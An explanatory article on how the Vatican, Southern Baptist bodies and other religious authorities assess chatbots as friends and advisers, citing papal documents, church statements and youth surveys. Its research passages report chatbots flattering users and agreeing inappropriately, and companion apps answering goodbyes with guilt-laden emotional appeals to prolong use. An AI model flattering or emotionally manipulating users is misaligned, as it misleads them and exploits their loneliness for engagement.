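# How religious institutions are shaping norms for AI companionship and counsel

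## Why do religious bodies speak about chatbots?

Religious authorities on several continents now issue guidance on whether believers may treat an AI chatbot as a friend or an adviser. Popes, church conventions, Islamic fatwa councils, rabbis, Buddhist monks and Hindu gurus have all addressed the subject. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, which produces text by predicting it from patterns in its training data. ChatGPT, the best known, reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). On 29 November 2026 Pope Leo XIV told young people at a parish in Rome that chatbots "are not friends" (Collins, *Chatbots can't be real friends, Pope Leo tells young people in Rome*, 2026).

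Most of this guidance concerns two uses of chatbots, companionship and counsel. AI companionship means using a chatbot as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, whether or not the company sold it for that purpose. Users of Replika, an app that offers each user a simulated companion, described something close to grief when the company removed its erotic role-play feature (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*).

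AI counsel means asking a chatbot for moral, religious or personal advice. Josh Franklin, a rabbi in East Hampton, New York, once asked ChatGPT for Jewish texts on forgiveness. The reply included the parable of the prodigal son, which comes from the Christian Gospels. Franklin told this story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Social Justice Webinar* in ChatGPT's early days. Chatbots have improved since then. Margarita Guillory, a scholar of religion at Boston University, says in *Should You Talk to God Using an App?* (Barlow, 2026) that early chatbots gave her simple answers about religion and stereotyped ones about Voodoo, while Google's Gemini gave far more nuanced answers in the summer of 2025.

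Even if chatbots gave better answers, clergy would still have an interest in them, because clergy regard giving counsel as their own work. Guillory asks, for example, whether a Catholic who confesses to a chatbot is doing the same thing as one who confesses to a priest. For a church with a hierarchy, this question concerns who holds authority as well as what is authentic.

Religious thinkers also make a theological argument about what a relationship is. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of theology and computer science who spoke alongside Franklin, drew on the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, who held that in an authentic relationship people look each other in the eye, speak and listen, help each other, and do so gladly. Herzfeld granted that chatbots are fairly good at speaking and listening, and that computers help people all the time. But she argued that AI cannot do these things gladly, because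 gladness requires consciousness, free will and emotion, and AI has none of them. Franklin reached the same conclusion through Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher who distinguished treating a person as a means to an end from truly meeting them.

Both speakers drew on Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together*, but the two nursing-home scenes they chose raise different worries. In one, residents took comfort from a robotic pet that only seemed to listen. In the other, a woman became so absorbed in a robotic baby that she ignored her visiting grandchild. Researchers can test the second worry, that machines replace human contact. The first, which Herzfeld raised, is harder to test because it holds even when the comfort is real, so a survey showing that users feel better would not answer it.

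Guillory also concedes that some people have needs that hierarchical institutions do not meet, and that many younger people are comfortable asking a chatbot very deep questions. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, makes a similar concession about people who lack emotional support elsewhere, and calls for religious leaders to help shape how these tools handle questions of faith.

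### How a chatbot comes to sound warm

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Developers then train it on selected pairs of requests and answers so that it replies as an assistant would. Finally, they show it pairs of answers that people have ranked and adjust it towards the preferred ones. If a user writes that a friend has died, the model produces condolences because its training made those words a likely continuation, and nothing in that process requires it to feel sorry.

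The same training also leaves chatbots prone to flattering users and affirming what they already believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. By the end of the second stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after the last stage, which uses human rankings. Many had blamed the rankings, on the theory that people reward flattery, but the rankings raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers' choice of training data may matter more than the public's taste for praise.

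Researchers at Meta, which has its own chatbots, also found that human preferences were a weak cause of inappropriate agreement (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). Telling the model about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real friendships with chatbots is uncertain, but a companion that remembers its user works with much the same kind of information.

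Companies may profit when these conversations run long, because many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which grow with use. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School had a language model play the user in six popular apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases the app replied with an emotional appeal, such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the increase, not enjoyment. The tactic can also backfire, since it made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others.

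Companion apps get more than ten times as many monthly sessions per user as general assistants, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). An investor's data deserves some caution, but US regulators have also taken an interest in engagement. The Federal Trade Commission's *Order to File a Special Report* (September 2025) required companies to explain how they make money from engagement with AI companions.

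General-purpose assistants are a less clear case. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it cared more about whether users had done what they came for. It also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly. By October 2026 ChatGPT carried advertising, which gives OpenAI a reason to value time spent that subscriptions alone did not give it.

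### How many people use chatbots this way

Pope Leo told the young people in Rome that he had seen a statistic about the high share of young people whose best friend is a chatbot. He did not name his source. Collins points to a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families. If that was the source, the pope overstated the survey's findings.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports on that survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago conducted in April and May 2025 with a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. The questionnaire defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way but excluded homework helpers and voice assistants. On this broad definition, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion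 at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. Only 9% described theirs as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious exchanges.

Other answers are more relevant to clergy. A third of the users had taken an important or serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person. Among all the teenagers, 31% found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as talking with friends. Among those aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted a companion's advice "quite a bit" or "completely", compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Still, 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. Common Sense Media campaigns to keep AI companions away from under-18s, but the survey's findings are more mixed than that position suggests.

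*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) describes the largest international survey. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online, in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

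Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warned that this correlation does not show which came first. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may draw people away from company, or something else may cause both. Researchers have since run trials that test cause directly. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship in the study were also especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, a role that youth ministers, imams and rabbis often fill. This held even after the researchers allowed for country, age, gender and relations with parents.

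Some religious organisations collect their own data on AI companions. Young Life, a Christian youth ministry, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in it than in some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

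The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in North Carolina, found that adults also have social interactions with chatbots, including 27% of American adults who use the internet. Children under 13 use AI too. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI of some kind, nearly a quarter of them every day. This survey counted all uses, including schoolwork, so it indicates how many children could start using AI for companionship, not how many have.

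### Whom a religious statement binds

Headlines about a religion "banning" or "approving" chatbot friends usually leave out what kind of document the story is based on. Five kinds come up repeatedly, and they differ in who writes them and who has to heed them.

| Document | Who issues it | How it comes about | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | The pope | The pope chooses the subject and signs the letter | Catholics, as teaching they should accept in good faith |
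| Convention resolution | Delegates to a church meeting, such as the Southern Baptist Convention's | Delegates vote on a draft text | Among Southern Baptists, no one |
| Church handbook | A church's central leadership, as among the Latter-day Saints | Leaders write it and revise it as needed | Local leaders, and members through them |
| Fatwa | A mufti (a scholar qualified to give one) or a council | Someone puts a question of Islamic law | Generally no one by force; the questioner may follow it or ask elsewhere |
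| Responsum | A rabbi or a rabbinical committee | Someone puts a question of halakha, Jewish religious law | By custom, the person who asked that rabbi; others weigh its reasoning |

An encyclical is among the weightiest documents a pope issues. The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of Catholic bishops held from 1962 to 1965, taught that Catholics owe "religious submission" of mind and will to a pope's authentic teaching even when he is not defining doctrine infallibly. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, Leo warned that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship. He made much the same point, with far less formal authority, in his remarks to the Rome parish. Neither statement sets a penalty for a Catholic who keeps a chatbot friend.

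Each congregation in the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, governs itself, so a resolution records what the delegates at one annual meeting thought, and no pastor has to act on it. A handbook is issued with less ceremony than a resolution but may change more behaviour, because it instructs people who hold office. A Latter-day Saint bishop (the lay leader of a local congregation) who wonders whether he may use AI for a particular task can check the handbook, and he answers to leaders above him.

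Fatwas and responsa normally begin with a believer's question. A fatwa on whether a Muslim may ask a chatbot for religious rulings therefore suggests that Muslims are already doing so, or at least that someone has asked whether it is allowed. The answer's authority depends heavily on the scholar's reputation. A Muslim who doubts one mufti can consult another, and rabbis often disagree in print, so two sound answers to the same question may conflict. Buddhism and Hinduism have no office with authority over the whole tradition. The authority of guidance there depends mostly on the standing of the teacher, monastery or organisation that gives it.

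Religious guidance on chatbots is a form of non-state governance, in which bodies other than governments issue rules and norms that steer conduct without the force of law. Professional codes and technical standards are other examples. Religious bodies work through sermons, schools, the confessional and the approval of fellow believers, and they can also put pressure on companies.

Such pressure worked in the early case of HadithGPT, a chatbot meant to answer questions about Islam from the hadiths, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Muslims objected that it went against their scholarly tradition, that hadiths alone could not answer every question, and that chatbots make mistakes. Its makers shut it down immediately, according to Johana Bhuiyan, the Guardian journalist who moderated the webinar with Franklin and Herzfeld. But HadithGPT depended on the goodwill of the people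 objecting. A company with a billion users, most of whom do not share any one faith, has much less reason to give way.

Some religious bodies also have government powers or diplomatic standing. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which issues fatwas on subjects from fasting to technology, is a government body. Egyptian courts must seek the opinion of its head, the Grand Mufti, before they pass a death sentence, though they need not follow it. In Malaysia, a fatwa can become legally binding on Muslims in a state once that state publishes it in its official gazette. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, exchanges ambassadors with most of the world's countries and is a permanent observer at the United Nations. A pope who wants rules on chatbots can therefore put the case to governments through his own diplomats, an option that Baptist conventions and rabbinical committees don't have.

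## What does the Vatican say about chatbots as friends and advisers?

The Vatican took a position on chatbot friendship before Leo XIV became pope in May 2025. In January of that year, its departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a joint note on AI and human intelligence. The note covers subjects including work, war and medicine, and eight of its 117 paragraphs are about human relationships. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that people need authentic relationships and that AI can only simulate them. Leo has kept to that position and added an explanation of how the simulation does harm.

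### From a note to an encyclical

The heads of the two dicasteries signed the note, and Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication. The note is mainly for those who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. The doctrinal department often uses notes to correct errors or judge practices that conflict with Catholic belief, but *AI and the Vatican* points out that this one has a different purpose. In *Antiqua et nova*, a commentary that shares the note's title, University of Vienna social ethicist Alexander Filipović describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI.

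Leo XIV addressed the subject on 24 January 2026 in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the World Day of Social Communications, the Church's annual observance devoted to the media. It contains his fullest description of what chatbots do to their users. In March he wrote about children and chatbots to the editor responsible for *Popotus*, an Italian Catholic weekly for young readers. The encyclical followed in May. In September he warned the crowd in St Peter's Square that relationships were becoming more virtual and less personal, according to *Pope Leo warns technology cannot replace the value of human relationships* (Peterson, 2026). He returned to the subject in November in his talk at the Rome parish.

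Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* raised the authority of the teaching more than it changed the content, because a pope was now saying in his own name what two departments had said with his predecessor's approval. It also placed the subject within the Church's Social Doctrine, the body of teaching on society and the economy that popes have developed since Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour. Leo XIV addressed it to all Christians and to everyone of goodwill. He declined to give a full treatment of AI because authoritative ones already existed, including some from within the Church.

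But not every sentence in an encyclical has the same authority. Leo begins his remarks on AI by warning that any statement about it may soon be out of date. In a 1990 instruction on the work of theologians, the Vatican's doctrinal office acknowledged that Church documents can be deficient in their judgments about particular circumstances. A Catholic who doubted that chatbots make people withdraw from company would therefore be questioning a pope's forecast rather than rejecting the Church's teaching that people need one another.

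### What a person has that a chatbot lacks

The Vatican's argument begins with the view that people exist for communion with others and that their intelligence finds its fullest expression in dialogue, collaboration and solidarity. This view rests on the Christian belief that God is a Trinity, three persons in one God, whose nature is to give himself in love, and that people, made in his image, fulfil themselves by doing the same. The Vatican also holds that body and soul form a single nature, so a person thinks, grieves and loves as a bodily creature.

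This definition does not depend on performance. The Turing Test counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, and the dicasteries object that it measures only how well the machine carries out certain intellectual tasks. They also worry about how such a standard would affect people. If being a person depended on fluent conversation, a chatbot might qualify and an unconscious patient would not. They hold that human worth comes from God and does not depend on any skill, so an unborn child or a frail old man has it in full.

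Leo XIV reaches a similar view of the person through language. He notes that the ancient Greeks used their word for "face" to mean a person, and he connects the Latin *persona* with the sound of a voice. Many linguists doubt the Latin derivation, and both words could also mean an actor's mask, but his argument doesn't depend on the etymology. He considers faces and voices sacred because each person meets others through them, so he says software that imitates faces, voices, empathy and friendship intrudes on the deepest level of communication.

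The dicasteries describe empathy as more than finding the right words. An empathetic person listens, recognises that the other is unique, grasps the meaning even of a silence, and understands the other's experience while remembering that it is not their own. In the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or friendship means. When developers say that models "learn", they mean statistical adaptation to data and feedback, whereas people learn by living through choices, mistakes and forgiveness. A chatbot trained as the previous section described can produce condolences without any of this.

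Leo also writes that developers "cultivate" AI more than they build it, and that its internal computations remain largely unknown. He still states flatly that AI has no experiences. He was just as definite in November, when he told the young people in Rome that chatbots are "not conscious", as Collins reported. His confidence comes from his view of the person, in which joy, pain and friendship belong to beings with a body and a life story, rather than from any inspection of the software. Some philosophers would reject that premise because they think software could in principle be conscious.

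In a footnote, the Vatican's dicasteries say that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", meaning that it would carry out the operations of a mind without being one. They are more guarded in the main text, where they say that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships.

The dicasteries therefore concluded that no one should misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so to commit fraud is a grave wrong. They also judged it immoral to use AI to deceive people in education or in relationships, including sexual ones. They attributed some of the confusion to practitioners talking about AI as if it were human, and explained in another footnote that they themselves used words such as "predict" only figuratively.

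### Losing the desire for company

A rule against deception doesn't address the many users who know that their companion is software. Leo XIV considers these users in paragraph 100 of the encyclical. He writes that simulated affection can mislead "less discerning users" into thinking there is someone on the other side. But he sees a greater danger, that a person may "gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections". He thinks this risk is highest where people lack real relationships and emotional bonds.

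A notice reminding users that they are talking to a machine could correct a false belief, but it would do much less for a woman who already knows that and has stopped wanting to see her friends.

In his January message, Leo XIV offered an explanation of how someone might reach that point. He wrote that because chatbots are "excessively 'affectionate'" and always available, they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". People who turn to them instead of to other people surround themselves with "a world of mirrors", in which everything is made "in our image and likeness". God uses almost the same words in the Book of Genesis when he creates human beings, but here users are creating something that resembles themselves.

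Leo goes on to say that other people are always different from us and that we have to learn how to relate to them. A companion that adapts to its user gives little practice at this. We can infer from his argument, though he doesn't quite spell it out, that someone used to a companion with no needs may come to find friends hard work, because friends get tired, disagree and have needs of their own.

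Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree more readily with a user when given that user's profile, which lends some support to the image of the mirror. The finding does not show that people who spend time with such a chatbot stop wanting human company.

The idea that machines might change what people want predates Leo's papacy. In 2025 the Vatican warned that AI could leave people with "a deep and melancholic dissatisfaction with interpersonal relations". It feared that children used to chatbots would learn to treat people in the same transactional way, and might see a teacher as just a source of information. It also quoted the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who thought machines less dangerous than the growing number of people "accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give".

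The dicasteries also express this worry in religious terms. They warn that substituting interactions with technology for relationships with God and other people risks exchanging those relationships for "a lifeless image". The biblical passages they cite condemn idolatry, and one recalls the golden calf that the Israelites worshipped. They suggest that AI may be more seductive than the idols the Psalms mock for having mouths that cannot speak, because AI can speak, or seems to. Yet they conclude that people who looked to AI as a higher power would be worshipping humanity, because AI is a product of human minds and writing.

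Readers who do not accept what Leo says about idols and the Trinity can still take his point about desire seriously, but it then becomes a prediction about behaviour, and he cites no study for it in paragraph 100. Later in the encyclical he cites psychological and psychiatric research on children's sleep, attention and relationships, but he says that research is about digital devices and social media. Gallup's finding on loneliness is consistent with his prediction but, as its researchers warned, cannot confirm it.

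The pope put the matter more simply to the young people in Rome. Collins reported him saying that those who chat with an algorithm are talking to something that "does not really exist" and only think they are having a dialogue. His warning again emphasizes the danger of mistaking a machine for a person, which the encyclical had treated as less serious, and it may be easier to explain to teenagers.

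Leo also told them that a true friend does not tell lies or make things up, and accepts you as you are "but also invites you to grow". A chatbot can offer unlimited acceptance, but one that developers have trained to flatter users will do badly at being truthful and helping them grow. A better one might point out a user's faults. He added that an authentic friendship involves Jesus, "who is truth", a condition that no improvement in the software could meet.

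### What Leo concedes

Alongside his warnings in paragraph 100, Leo XIV concedes that people may enjoy it when a chatbot imitates a friend, an adviser or even someone who loves them, and that this is "at times genuinely helpful", even though the chatbot feels nothing. On this view, even the comfort of a robotic pet, which troubled Noreen Herzfeld, could do some good.

He doesn't say when it does, but the Vatican had offered a rough test the year before. AI can contribute to a person's growth if it helps people form genuine connections with each other, but it does harm if it replaces those connections. A man who has fallen out with his brother would pass the test if he rehearsed a difficult phone call with a chatbot and then made the call, but not if he told the chatbot what he would have told his brother and never called.

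Leo makes similar allowances elsewhere. In the encyclical he praises tools that help people organise the care they give each other, and he asks readers neither to "demonize nor idolize" technology. In the January message he allows that a chatbot's human manner can be entertaining, though he calls it deceptive in the same sentence. Three days before the encyclical appeared, he spoke to scholars of digital communication in Rome. In that address, Leo XIV's *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"* (2026), he condemned the damage done "when chatbots and other technologies exploit our need for human relationships", but closed by hoping for "a restored trust in technology".

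Someone housebound or recently widowed, with no one else to talk to, may gain more than most from a chatbot's company, but by Leo's account is also among those most at risk from it. The Vatican's answer in 2025 was to call on Christians to identify with the poor and suffering and to console those in sorrow. This places the duty on parishes and neighbours more than on the lonely. Where no one visits, the choice may be between simulated company and none, and Leo does not rank the two in his paragraph on the subject.

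He is stricter about chatbots for children. Aleteia's *Pope to parents* (2026) quotes his letter to Marco Girardo, director of the Catholic daily *Avvenire*, for the anniversary of *Popotus*. He wrote that adults must not let children believe that chatbots can be "their best friends or the oracle of universal knowledge". He feared that relying too much on AI would weaken children's ability to relate to others and dull their creativity. He also advised the young readers, among other things, to trust those who love them, have the courage to ask forgiveness and make peace.

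### Advice, judgment and conscience

The word "oracle" also appears in the January message, where Leo XIV criticises people who treat AI as an all-knowing friend and a source of "all advice". He says these systems present "statistical probability as knowledge", so their answers are at best close to the truth and sometimes plain delusion. He also says that people who avoid the effort of thinking gradually lose the ability. Better models weaken the first objection but may strengthen the second, because people have less reason to check an adviser that is usually right.

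In the encyclical, Leo XIV identifies three features of AI in personal use that call for care. The first is that answers come quickly and easily, which encourages people to look for ready-made ones and weakens their own judgment. The second is that the answers seem objective, so users may overlook the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained the system. Leo extends this concern by asking developers to open their ethical frameworks to public debate. The third is that AI imitates human communication.

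Leo thinks that teaching people about AI includes teaching them when not to use it. He cites Plato, who wrote that people learn the deepest things slowly, by discussing ideas together and striking them like flint until a spark appears. A chatbot can discuss ideas, but Leo worries that its quick answers will take away "the desire to ask questions", much as its affectionate replies may take away the desire for friends.

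Moral advice raises a further issue because Catholics believe that each person must follow conscience, the inner judgment of what is right to do in a particular situation. According to the Vatican, only a human being can hear and act on conscience, because only a human being acts freely and accepts the consequences. The dicasteries quote Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes "a technical choice" among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, while people can decide in their hearts. The dicasteries add that people who follow an AI system's output remain responsible for the power they have given it, and warn users against depending on AI too heavily for their decisions.

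None of this forbids a Catholic to ask a chatbot a moral question. Catholic teaching expects people to seek advice, and the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, lists the advice of competent people among the aids to a sound decision. The question is whether a chatbot can count as a competent adviser. A priest or a wise aunt judges good and evil, grasps the ultimate meaning of a situation and bears responsibility for what follows, however imperfectly, but Leo writes in the encyclical that AI does none of these things.

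A book bears no responsibility either, and Catholics have consulted manuals of moral theology for centuries. A chatbot that summarised such a manual accurately could be as useful as the manual. But unlike a book, a chatbot adjusts its answer to the person asking, and Leo XIV wrote in January that this continuous adjustment makes chatbots surprisingly good at covert persuasion. Someone hoping to hear that he need not apologise to his wife will get that answer more easily from a chatbot that adjusts to him than from a manual.

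Margarita Guillory raised the subject of confession in the previous section. Under a Catholic law that predates chatbots, only a priest can administer the sacrament. A Catholic may find it helpful to tell a chatbot about a sin, but this does not count as confession.

### Who bears the blame

Leo XIV cautions people who use chatbots but reserves his firmest moral language for those who profit from them. Paragraph 170 of the encyclical addresses the "digital attention economy", in which companies earn money by holding people's attention. Leo writes that many of these companies design platforms and services to capture users' time, exploiting their vulnerabilities and weakening their inner freedom. He says a business model that thrives on human weakness treats the person "as a means rather than as an end", and that those who design or finance it bear moral responsibility.

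Rabbi Josh Franklin used a similar distinction, from Martin Buber, to judge the conversation between user and chatbot, while Leo applies his to the company behind the chatbot. The user thinks of the chatbot as a friend, but the company may treat the user as a source of attention to sell. Leo's criticism also covers those who finance such systems.

The description in paragraph 170 fits some companion apps well, though the paragraph doesn't mention chatbots. In the Harvard experiments, emotional replies to a goodbye kept people talking for reasons other than enjoyment, which comes close to what Leo means by exploiting a vulnerability. The paragraph applies less clearly to an assistant designed to finish a task quickly, and users of the same assistant may want different things from it.

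Leo calls for "digital sobriety", which means learning restraint in the use of technology. But he writes that parents alone will find it hard to resist businesses that make money from attention, so he asks lawmakers for rules such as age limits. In the January message, he had also asked the people who run online platforms to consider the common good just as they care for the well-being of their own children.

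### From friends to partners

Leo's documents discuss friendship much more than romance. Robert Brennan (2026) applied the encyclical to romance a month after it appeared, in *AI 'partners' are perfect. That's not what God intended for us*, written for Angelus News, the news service of the Archdiocese of Los Angeles. He argues that young people's "relationships" with AI are not what the pope had in mind, and that a computer-generated entity can give only what its creator programmed it to give.

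That last claim is weaker than the encyclical's own account. Leo says that developers do not design every detail of these systems and do not fully understand them, so a chatbot can produce things that nobody programmed. Brennan has a better argument in the image of the mirror. An AI partner's responses depend heavily on what its user puts in, and a partner who adapts to every wish makes few demands. This objection would hold even if the software kept surprising its makers.

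A passage by Leo XIV on the dream of engineering away human limits also lends support to Brennan's complaint about perfection. He writes that people often mature through weakness, illness and failure, and that compassion has its place within those limits. He adds that anyone who loves must expect to suffer, and that eliminating suffering entirely would also eliminate love and desire. By this reasoning, a relationship with an AI partner that never falls ill, disappoints or needs forgiveness lacks some of the conditions in which people learn to love.

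A Catholic would struggle to defend an AI partner as a form of marriage, since in the same encyclical Leo describes the family as founded on the lasting union of a man and a woman. It would be easier to disagree with Brennan about the facts, for instance by arguing that an AI partner can help a widower practise talking about his feelings until he is ready to meet people again. Leo allows for that possibility when he concedes that simulated love is sometimes helpful, but research would be needed to show whether it happens often.

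## What do Protestant churches and the Latter-day Saints advise?

Catholics can turn to a papal encyclical for guidance on AI companions. The Southern Baptist Convention has no pope, so its pastors look to advice from its agencies and resolutions from its annual meetings. The convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which works on public policy and moral questions, began publishing on AI in 2019. It first wrote about AI in general and only later about chatbots that counsel or befriend people.

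### Two early statements

In April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, the ERLC released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, signed by over 70 leaders. Christianity Today (2019) reported that Russell Moore, then the commission's president, said no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI, and that he wanted the church to be proactive.

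Each of the statement's 12 articles lists what the signatories affirm and deny. They deny that people should ever credit technology with human identity, worth or moral agency, and they call AI unworthy of "man's hope, worship, or love". They also condemn using AI for sexual purposes and hold that it should not replace sex between husband and wife. No article deals with friendship.

The signatories were more permissive about counsel. They approved of AI that helps people reason and make moral decisions, as long as people remain responsible for the decisions. By this standard, a woman deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home could ask a chatbot to set out the considerations, but could not excuse her choice by saying the chatbot had recommended it.

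In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, known as messengers, met in New Orleans and adopted a resolution on AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes it as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. The messengers said that human worth does not depend on what people do or contribute, and the Vatican later said much the same. They asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with care, and asked users to be honest and never use it to deceive others. They did not mention companions or counselling, although ChatGPT had been available for six months.

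### Sermons, counselling and a lonely teenager

The ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches from September 2025, reprints both documents and applies their principles to 12 situations pastors might face. The commission's research team starts from the view that AI is not a neutral tool, because it steers users towards efficiency and convenience, which Christian life often doesn't require. The researchers describe real community as "messy, time consuming, inefficient, and difficult", and they want Christians to use AI to strengthen contact between people.

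In one situation, several pastors who are starting new churches while working other jobs complain that they lack time to prepare sermons. One of them knows a pastor who preaches AI-drafted sermons after light editing. The researchers call it broadly "unwise and unethical" to let AI replace the work of preparation. They believe that God changes the preacher through his study of the text, and that a congregation suffers when its pastor skips that study. They also warn that AI systems make mistakes and may favour interpretations that Baptists reject. They would still let a pastor use AI as one tool among many, preferably after his own study and research.

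The researchers are more relaxed about other uses of AI. They think it can be very useful for administration, provided nobody mistakes an automated message for a personal one. It can also translate for migrants who attend the church, though a native speaker should check written translations.

They are much stricter about counselling. In one scenario, a church member wants biblical counselling, which applies the Bible to personal problems, but faces a long waiting list, so she asks her pastor whether she may use a chatbot service that offers talk therapy. The researchers "highly discourage" it. They say her pastor should instead learn about her troubles himself, consult the leaders of the church's women's ministry and help her find further care. In their view, sending her to a chatbot would imply that the church cannot look after its own members and that her problems do not deserve its time.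 They add that chatbots are impersonal and are not competent to interpret and apply Scripture.

This advice depends on the pastor having time and skill, and the pastors who asked about sermons had too little time even to prepare for Sunday. The researchers do not discuss whether the woman might use the chatbot as a stopgap while she waits. Better software has already improved chatbots' answers about religion, and it could weaken the researchers' point about Scripture. It would not affect their main reason, which is that she needs fellow believers to stay with her through a difficult period.

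In the last situation, a couple tell their pastor that their teenage son has withdrawn from other people and talks to a chatbot to ease his loneliness. They have found discussions of sexuality and self-harm in his chat history. The researchers say such cases often need direct and immediate intervention. They recommend honest conversations, shared access to his devices, full use of parental controls and professional help as needed. They don't think a ban alone would work, though they accept that parents may sometimes need one. The son also needs people who will keep giving him their time, so the researchers ask churches to invest in youth work and answer young people's questions about purpose, relationships and sexuality.

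The researchers concede that relationships with chatbots are easier than human ones, and they say this is why a teenager needs sustained support to give up a chatbot relationship. Pope Leo XIV would probably agree, but he also concedes that a chatbot's simulated sympathy can be "genuinely helpful", and the researchers do not.

They also blame companies for presenting conversation with machines as normal. They note that adults also become dependent on chatbots, but none of the 12 situations involves an adult with an AI friend or partner. A pastor whose parishioner prefers a chatbot to her husband would have to work out an answer from the general principles.

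### What the Brentwood Statement allows and forbids

On 10 April 2026 Lifeway Christian Resources, the convention's publishing house, brought pastors, professors and representatives of Southern Baptist organisations to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, to write a statement on AI in ministry. Jason Thacker, an ethicist who directs the ERLC's research institute, was the main drafter. In *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings*, Waggoner (2026) links the project to a Lifeway survey that found some churchgoers sceptical about AI's influence in ministry.

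Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) sets out seven principles, such as pursuing wisdom and protecting privacy. It is written for ministers and covers how a pastor should work more than what members do at home.

For preaching and teaching, the guidance allows AI for brainstorming, research, writing and editing, subject to "the lens of wisdom". AI cannot replace studying, preparing or teaching. Whatever a minister publishes under his name must be his own work, and he must check any information he gets from AI. He should also discuss his use of AI openly with the church's leaders, staff, volunteers and congregation. The guidance suggests that a use he cannot be open about may be one that would make people doubt his integrity.

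This goes further than the ERLC's guide, which warned against deception but did not advise pastors to tell their congregations whenever AI had helped with a sermon. Disclosure is also easier to check than whether a pastor used AI wisely, because church members can ask him if he used a chatbot but cannot tell if he prayed over the passage first.

The drafters say that AI should "never replace counseling, personal discipleship, and mentoring", because they consider it impersonal however well it imitates human connection. Discipleship is the long work of forming a believer in the faith. They also forbid presenting AI as a substitute for missionaries or evangelists, though it may help them.

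The word "replace" still allows some uses of AI. A pastor who asked a chatbot for Bible passages on grief before visiting a widow would not be replacing the visit. Under the drafters' advice on privacy, the pastor would still need to be very careful about entering her story, since a company might use it in ways she never agreed to. A church that told members to take their troubles to a chatbot instead of a pastor would clearly contradict the statement.

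The drafters never mention companion apps or members who befriend chatbots. They come closest when they say that Christians must not blur the line between humanity and machines, and that leaders should teach their people to think critically about AI. Southern Baptist pastors will find more guidance on chatbot friendships in the ERLC's guide from the previous year.

### What the conventions voted on

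Lifeway released the Brentwood Statement on 8 June 2026, the day before the Southern Baptist Convention met in Orlando. The messengers adopted 11 resolutions on subjects including assisted suicide, immigration and antisemitism, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). None was about AI, and the term does not appear in the full draft texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions*. Prominent Southern Baptists support the Brentwood Statement, but the messengers did not adopt a resolution endorsing it.

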